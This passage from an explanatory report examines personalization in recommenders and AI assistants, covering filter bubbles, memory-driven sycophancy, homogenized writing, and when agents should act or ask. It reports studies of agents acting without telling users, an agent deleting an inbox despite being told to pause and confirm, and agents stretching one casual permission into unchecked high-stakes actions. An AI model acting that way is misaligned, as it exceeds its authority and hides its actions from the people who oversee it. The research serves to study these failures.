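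After a single round of training, users with similar profiles became slightly more alike, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated retraining, every system except random recommendation made them more alike than their tastes justified, and the added similarity did not benefit them. The users who benefited least from a system were generally those whose choices it had made most similar to their nearest neighbor's.

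Chaney and colleagues also compared pairs of users picked at random. A popularity list made them most alike, as one would expect of a population model. Matrix factorization and recommendations from friends had a smaller effect, and matching on item descriptions had the smallest. So individual models can also make the whole population more uniform.

This simulation demonstrates a mechanism, but its users lacked some defences that real ones have. Their tastes never changed and they never got bored. Simulations that use language models as users are only partly more realistic. In *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 simulated viewers reacted to short videos, and the variety of what they watched fell sharply in the first few rounds. However, the study counts a viewer as being in a filter bubble if they have seen fewer categories than the median viewer, so if everyone's range shrank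 by half, the share of viewers in a bubble would stay the same.

A designer can correct for the loop by recording how likely the system was to show each item. Suppose the app shows science stories 30% of the time and political ones 70% of the time. Weighting each observation by one over its probability makes the log resemble one in which Joe saw both equally often. In a preliminary trial by Chaney and colleagues, weighting reduced the excess similarity and increased the benefit to users. Weighting can't help with items that had no chance of being shown, so the system must do some exploration.

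Some evidence from a live system also suggests that exploration need not reduce revenue much. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a source of unexpected items that the Chinese shopping app Taobao added to its homepage. A language model proposes items from a summary of the user's history, and the usual system then ranks them with everything else. An item counts as a pleasant surprise if the user clicks on it and had seen nothing from its narrow category in the last ten days on which they visited. Clicks on such items rose by 29.56% and purchases of them by 27.6%, while overall revenue barely changed. In a longer test, total transaction volume rose by 0.98%. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which owns Taobao, and a purchase is a limited measure of whether someone's interests have widened.

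### Estimating a shift before launch

Live experiments detect a change in users only after it has happened. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate it before a new recommender reaches anyone. As in matrix factorization, an item's value to the user is x_t·u_t, where u_t holds the user's preferences at time t and x_t describes the item. The method has four steps:

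1. Collect logs of what earlier recommenders displayed and what people chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences, so the designer assumes a formula that turns preferences into choices and adjusts the model until its predicted choices match the real ones.
3. Have the new recommender pick some items, simulate the person's choice, add it to their history and infer their preferences again.
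4. Repeat the third step many times, and compare the resulting preferences with a reference.

People's tastes change anyway, so the choice of reference matters. One option is the user's initial preferences. Another is what the researchers call natural preference shifts, meaning the preferences that the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random. The distance from the reference is

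D = Σ E[ x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t(reference) ]

where the sum runs over time and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose Joe's preferences start at 0.8 for science and 0.2 for politics, and that a recommender changes them to 0.1 and 0.9. A political story is now worth 0.9 to him, but by his original preferences it is worth 0.2, so it adds 0.7 to the distance. A designer who looked only at engagement would record a success.

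The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences adapted to what they expected to see. The simulation made some preferences easier to satisfy than others. Each column of the table shows how the same recommendations rate under a different set of preferences.

| Recommender | User's preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
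| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that maximized long-term engagement did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which helps explain why a company might not adopt it.

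The figures above assume that the designer knows exactly how preferences change. When the researchers learned this from logs instead, the method still ranked the systems correctly, but it made the unpenalized one look safer than it was, with an estimated total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. The penalty also discourages good changes. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from their initial preferences, and the method penalizes this shift because it doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

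An assistant has no obvious equivalent of a random recommender. The closest baseline is probably the generic model, without personalization. A developer could estimate how people's requests and choices would change over several months with each version. The comparison would measure only the effect of personalization, because the generic model influences people too.

### Selective exposure in conversation

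People tend to look for information that agrees with them, which psychologists call selective exposure. An assistant may strengthen this tendency because users put their questions in their own words and usually get one answer, whereas a feed or search page displays many items at once. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) found that people using conversational search asked more questions that leaned toward their existing view than people using ordinary web search. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the language model an opinion, and the bias grew when that opinion agreed with the user's.

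The study measured what people asked for, so it doesn't show that their views became more extreme over time. The effect appeared even without stored information about them, which suggests that a designer can't prevent narrowing simply by leaving out personalization, because the model can infer from a user's wording which answer they would like.

Stored context can also make models more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how models answered with and without context from two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They distinguished giving overly affirmative answers from reflecting the user's own viewpoint. Models generally became more affirmative with context, and a stored summary of the user had the largest effect, with a reported increase of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more affirmative even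 when the context was synthetic, so part of the effect doesn't depend on who the user is. Models reflected users' viewpoints more only when they could infer those viewpoints correctly.

The second result is a problem for designers because better inference, which normally makes an individual model more useful, here also makes the model more likely to repeat the user's opinions. The sample was small, and the models date from 2025. After it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI described a similar effect, saying that memory makes flattery worse in some cases.

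*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model personalizes political content. The 9,848 test sessions came from the viewing histories and YouTube suggestions in the bot experiments. Each contained ten videos that a person had watched in a row and the 30 that YouTube suggested next. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, reordered the 30 suggestions.

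One version of the instructions asked only for a good match with the person's history. The other also asked for a variety of topics and viewpoints and told the model to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down the list. The researchers also ranked the videos without a language model, by how similar their text was to the history. The scores below are for right-leaning sessions, which made up most of the data. Each score is the chance that a video of the given kind ranks above one of another kind, so 0.50 means no preference.

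| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Text similarity | Models told to personalize | Models with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the person's main topics | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Shares the person's politics | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.13–0.24 lower than without them |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

The models that only personalized found more relevant videos, but they also favored videos that shared the person's politics, although nobody had told them to consider politics. This made the top ten less politically varied. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not, and in a separate test it refused 590 of 600 explicit requests to favor partisan videos. The study doesn't establish whether the safeguard behind those refusals also kept it from promoting conspiratorial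 or extreme videos.

Political videos about one subject often share a viewpoint, so a model that matches topics may also match politics. To separate the two, the researchers built artificial sessions in which every suggested video was on the same topic. The models still ranked videos from the viewer's own political side higher. For example, after a session of strongly conservative videos about immigration, strongly conservative videos scored 0.80 to 0.89.

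The extra instructions helped, but they removed most of the gain in relevance. Compared with YouTube's order, the instructed models still matched topics slightly better and were much less likely to promote extreme videos, while the political variety of the top ten was about the same. Whether personalization narrowed the range therefore depended on a few sentences in the prompt.

These results cover only what a system would show, because nobody watched the new lists. GPT-4o-mini did the labelling as well as some of the ranking, and human reviewers agreed with only 62% of its conspiratorial or extreme labels. Still, the contrast with YouTube's own order matters for assistants. YouTube's recommender, after years of adjustment, favored neither the viewer's side nor the other, while a language model told simply to fit the user showed the behavior that critics had worried about.

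### How a common model makes people alike

One way to avoid these risks is to give everyone the same model, since a population model can't put people in separate bubbles. But it can make people more alike, as the popularity list did in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, and so narrow the range of what they write and think.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with these ideas to be better and more creative, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another, which no single writer could have noticed.

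When a system makes its users more alike, it can move them toward one culture's norms. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own culture, with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western styles and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans. Gârbacea cites research in which models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated, Western groups more closely than those of others, and in which models asked to describe a wedding usually described a Western one.

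Writing assistants can also shift users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favor one side. They argued for that side more often in their posts, and in a later survey their own opinions had shifted the same way. If millions of people use an assistant with the same leaning, a small shift in each of them would make public opinion more uniform.

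Like the feed experiments, these studies were short, and the effects they found may fade once people stop using the assistant. The opinion study also used a deliberately slanted model, so it tests what a shared model can do rather than what a typical one does.

These writing experiments compared an assistant with no assistant, or one shared assistant with another, so they don't show whether personalized assistants would preserve variety. In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, personal recommendations widened each person's range but still made people more alike, which is a reason for doubt. A direct test would compare three groups of writers: one with no assistant, one with a generic model and one with a model that knows each writer's earlier work. It would need to measure both how much each person's writing varies from piece to piece and how much different people's writing overlaps, because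 a personalized assistant could keep Ann's writing distinct from Joe's while making everything Ann writes sound the same.

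## Deciding what stays the same for every user

A designer can use an individual model for some of an assistant's behaviors and a shared model for others. For example, the assistant can write in each user's preferred tone and still give all of them the same facts. Which behaviors should vary depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do, which is usually more in an assistant than in a recommender.

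### Ten suggestions or one action

Suppose that each suggestion suits the user with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten suits is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

An assistant that uses the same model but gives a single answer succeeds 20% of the time. It would have to succeed 89% of the time to match the list. The personalized reward models tested on PRISM predicted only 62% to 68% of choices, even with just two answers to choose between.

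The list's real advantage is smaller, because suggestions from one model tend to fail together. If the ten films are five similar war films and five similar comedies, and the viewer would like either all or none of each group, the chance of a hit falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

Mistakes in a list also do little harm, since the viewer skips the bad films in a few seconds. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) draws the same contrast between chatbots and agents, which are assistants that can act through other software. A user who spots a chatbot's error can ignore the answer, but an agent's error changes something outside the conversation, and the agent may base its next steps on that error.

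An assistant can recover some of the list's advantage by offering choices. Three independent flight suggestions would include a suitable one 49% of the time. But the user then has to read them, which is part of the work the assistant was meant to save.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

An unsure assistant can leave things as they are, act on the individual model's prediction, or ask and wait for approval. The table compares the expected costs when the prediction is right 90% of the time and asking takes 50 cents' worth of the principal's time, as in the earlier rule for asking. The default for every user is to leave things as they are.

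| Possible action | Leave things alone | Act on the prediction | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.09 | 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Delete it permanently | 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.09 | 0.1 × $50 = $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 0.9 × $40 = $36.00 | 0.1 × $300 = $30.00 | $0.50 |

The individual model is equally accurate in all three rows. The assistant should archive the newsletter, because the user can easily find it again. It shouldn't delete the newsletter permanently, but it doesn't need to ask about deleting it either, because keeping an unwanted newsletter does almost no harm. It should ask before buying the ticket, because both a wrong purchase and a missed fare are expensive.

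Being able to undo a mistake helps only if the principal learns of it in time. Suppose the airline refunds the ticket within a day for a $5 fee. If the assistant always reports what it bought, acting costs 0.1 × $5 = $0.50 on average, the same as asking. If it reports only half its purchases and the principal misses the rest, acting costs 0.1 × (0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $300) = $15.25.

Current agents often act without telling the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one record. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the user could undo the action. In another version, 12 agents took a reversible action, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs where they did so.

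Some actions are also harder to reverse than others. A refund may take a week, and a sender can apologize for a rude email but can't unsend it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a safety check that works out the steps needed to reverse an action and shows them to the user before they approve it, so they can judge how hard a mistake would be to undo.

The order of steps can make a reversible task irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one. The agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and left the user with no flight. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, each with a task the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version in which it should stop or ask. An agent that acts at random can't get more than 25% of the pairs right. The best of 17 models got 59.5%, and 13 got less than half.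 Each model tried each task only once, and developers have released stronger models since.

Telling an agent to ask first may not be enough. Goldman (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched her agent delete her entire inbox after she had told it to pause and ask for confirmation. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) takes the approval step away from the agent and has a separate program write the confirmation message from the exact action. Each approval covers one execution, and if the action changes, the user has to approve it again. A user who explains why they want to cancel when asked has not yet approved the cancellation.

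### How a permission spreads

Frequent requests for approval annoy people, and they may tell the assistant to stop asking. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how agents later use that permission. They gave agents 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then saved a note for future sessions.

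In a new session, the agent received the note and a simulated high-stakes task, such as a change to a payment system. Looking into the task would reveal a reason to check before acting. With no note, the two main models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, acted without checking less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet acted without checking in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%. Permission given during coding chores also led to unchecked actions in everyday non-coding tasks.

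Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Better notes alone wouldn't solve the problem, since giving the agents the raw conversation instead still raised the rate of overgeneralizing to between 10% and 60%. Liang and colleagues built these tasks so that the old permission never applied, so the figures show how badly an agent can overgeneralize but don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

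The agents treated one remark about a small chore as a settled preference about everything. Shrinkage, with the ten-to-one ratio used earlier, would give one observation a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, even for similar chores. The agents had no observations about payments.

### The personalization tax

Personalization can also weaken abilities unrelated to the user's preferences, which Dong and colleagues call the personalization tax. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained a separate copy on each user's choices. When they tested the copies on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. Their overview of methods also lists this problem for personalized models that share information between users, and the pooled model is the only one listed without it.

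Accuracy fell sharply for the artificial users of P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM but stayed roughly stable for the human annotators of TL;DR. Further training may reduce safety whatever the data, as the title of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) indicates, but if that were the whole explanation, the TL;DR copies should have lost accuracy too. The loss probably depends on how far a user's choices depart from what the model had already learned. Dong and colleagues used models from the LLaMA-2 generation, released in 2023, so the 20% is a poor guide to the size of the loss today.

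Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a 2026 reward model. Recent studies instead test how a shared model responds to information about the user, which is how the leading products personalize. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. On questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, whose answers don't depend on who is asking, a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%.

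Personal information harmed advice much more. Without user information, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that were useful to a given person. With a profile, it mentioned 34%, and with retrieved memories alone, 66%. Most of the irrelevant remarks about the user disappeared when models were instructed to consider first whether they needed the personal information, but the advice hardly became broader. GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% without user information. The memories were synthetic and language models did most of the judging, although six human annotators agreed with about 84% to 90% of the judgments they checked.

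*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) found that harmless memories can make an agent less safe. In one case, memories of hiking led an agent to treat a harmful request as a question about campfires. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 9% of such requests without memory and 21–31% with it, depending on the memory system. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose less, from 23% to 27–30%. Safety usually declined less when systems stored general summaries instead of detailed episodes, which is a reason to store less.

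Users don't consistently prefer personalized answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with their memories and one without. The researchers chose pairs in which memory had made a substantial difference.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without memory |
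|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% |

Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 60% to 31%. Personalization may therefore help with one underlying model and hurt with another. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, that is the rate expected if each person picked their favorite about 80% of the time, so even a perfect model of one person's preferences would often seem wrong.

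### The case for common behavior

Gârbacea raises another objection to her own position. When everyone uses the same model, people know what to expect and are treated equally, and outsiders can hold the developer to account. Billions of different assistants could each fail in a different way.

The number of tests an audit needs shows how serious the objection is. An auditor who asks a common model 1,000 questions learns how it treats everyone. If a personalized assistant misbehaves for 2% of user profiles, the share of vulnerable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the auditor would need to repeat the questions with 149 random profiles to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected profile (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). If it misbehaves for one profile in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 profiles.

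Gârbacea answers that the choice between shared standards and personalization is a false one, since an assistant can personalize within limits. She divides behavior into three groups:

1. Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise should vary with the user.
2. Value-laden or sensitive topics may vary only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.
3. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people must stay the same, whatever the user prefers.

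This makes the audit easier, because a tester can ask one question under many profiles and check that the facts don't change. She justifies the division by arguing that style mainly affects the user, while harm and falsehood affect others. That doesn't quite explain the third group, since a wrong answer about someone's own medication mostly harms the person who asked. A better reason for keeping facts the same for everyone is that people usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell when an assistant has changed it to please them.

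A preference about tone can also affect a model's accuracy. In a second experiment by Liang and colleagues, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. Given notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. Given notes from these conversations, models reported flaws in 46% to 65% of sound arguments in four of five cases, compared with at most 4% without notes. Developers should therefore test accuracy with personal preferences switched on.

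### Borderline cases

Some parts of financial advice about risk should be the same for every user, and others should vary. If a fund has a one-in-ten chance of losing 40% of its value in a year, the assistant should give every user that figure, but whether the fund suits them depends on the person. Someone with thirty years until retirement may be able to wait out a $4,000 loss on savings of $10,000, but someone buying a house next spring can't. The assistant should ask about those circumstances, and separately about how much loss the person would accept. It shouldn't infer either from an enthusiastic chat about cryptocurrency. Gârbacea counts risk tolerance among the preferences that properly change with context, so an answer about retirement savings shouldn't carry over to savings for a house. The assistant should also ask again after a large change in the person's finances.

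Adapting to a user's expertise can conflict with safety. A nurse who asks about a drug may want technical language, which the assistant can use. But the maximum dose and the warning signs of an overdose should be the same for everyone, especially as the assistant may have wrongly inferred that the user is a nurse.

On political questions, such as whether rent caps work, the assistant can adjust the examples and the length of the answer, but should present the same evidence and main arguments to people on both sides. Models don't do this reliably. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in users' profiles, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side.

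### An assistant that drafts email and books travel

Suppose an assistant has 12 observations of its user, who edited eight email drafts, booked three flights, and once gave a client a colleague's phone number.

| Preference | Evidence | What should govern |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of emails | Eight edited drafts | Shrunk estimate |
| Seat | Three flights, all in aisle seats | Shrunk estimate, displayed for approval with the booking |
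| Spending limit | Fares of $180, $240 and $310 | Question |
| Sharing contacts | One phone number shared | Default: never without approval |

For tone, suppose the average user's emails score 6 on a ten-point scale of formality and the principal's eight edited drafts average 3. With the usual ratio of ten, those drafts get a weight of 8/(8 + 10) = 0.44, so the assistant should aim for 6 − 0.44 × 3 = 4.7. A wrong guess takes a few seconds to fix, because the principal reads each draft before sending it. If most of the eight drafts went to close colleagues, the estimate for a letter to a stranger should stay closer to 6. An assistant that sends email without review should also be more cautious, because an overly casual letter to a judge can't be taken back.

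Seat preferences are probably steadier than tone preferences, so the population average might count as only two observations. If half of all travelers prefer the aisle, the estimated chance that this principal does too, after three aisle choices, is (2 × 0.5 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. Under the rule for asking, a one-in-five chance of a $20 seat change would justify a question. But the principal has to approve the purchase anyway, so the assistant can fill in an aisle seat and let the principal change it on the same screen with almost no extra effort.

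The three fares average $243, but the spending limit could be $320 or $1,000, and the employer may have set it. Each booking shows only that the principal accepted that price. More bookings of the same kind wouldn't identify the limit, so the assistant should ask. The limit needs a stated scope, such as $350 for domestic flights, so that the assistant doesn't apply it to hotels. Until it has an answer, the assistant should get approval for every purchase. Afterwards, a program outside the language model should enforce the limit.

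Sharing a contact's number with a client affects the contact, who had no say, and it can't be undone. Even if all 12 observations had been of the principal sharing numbers, they would be evidence of the principal's habits and wouldn't show that the colleagues had consented. For every user, the assistant should therefore ask each time, naming the contact and the recipient, and the approval shouldn't extend to anyone else.

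### Letting the principal see, correct and delete

Gârbacea argues that people should be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, and that preferences they set themselves should override inferred ones. For the travel assistant, a useful entry would list the preference (aisle seat), the evidence (three flights), the scope (flights only) and what the assistant may do without asking. Reading a note is not enough to judge its risk, because Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. The settings page could therefore also preview how each entry would change what the assistant does.

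A correction should override the system's estimate. Suppose the principal changes "aisle" to "window." If the system counted this as one more observation, its estimate for the aisle would fall only from 0.8 to (2 × 0.5 + 3)/(2 + 4) = 0.67, and it would keep booking aisle seats. When an entry is deleted, the system should also stop using the three flights as evidence. Otherwise, a background process that reviews past activity may write the same entry again.

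*Avoiding Over-Personalization with Rule-Guided Knowledge Graph Adaptation for LLM Recommendations* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2025) offers some evidence that editing a profile works better than asking a model to ignore part of it. The study used recipe ratings from 20 users with strong habits, such as rating Italian dishes highly when they contained tomato. The goal was to recommend dishes that broke the habit, such as an Italian dish without tomato. The system did this 25% of the time with the profile unchanged, 33% after some of the entries behind the habit were deleted, and 19% when told in plain language to avoid the habit. With that instruction, 62% of its suggestions missed the original request altogether. The test was small, and larger models may follow such instructions better than the one used, which had only 0.6 billion parameters.

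Few people open settings pages, so the assistant can also show a saved preference when it is about to act on it. The approval screen for the next flight could show the aisle seat preference, the three bookings it is based on, and buttons to change or forget it.
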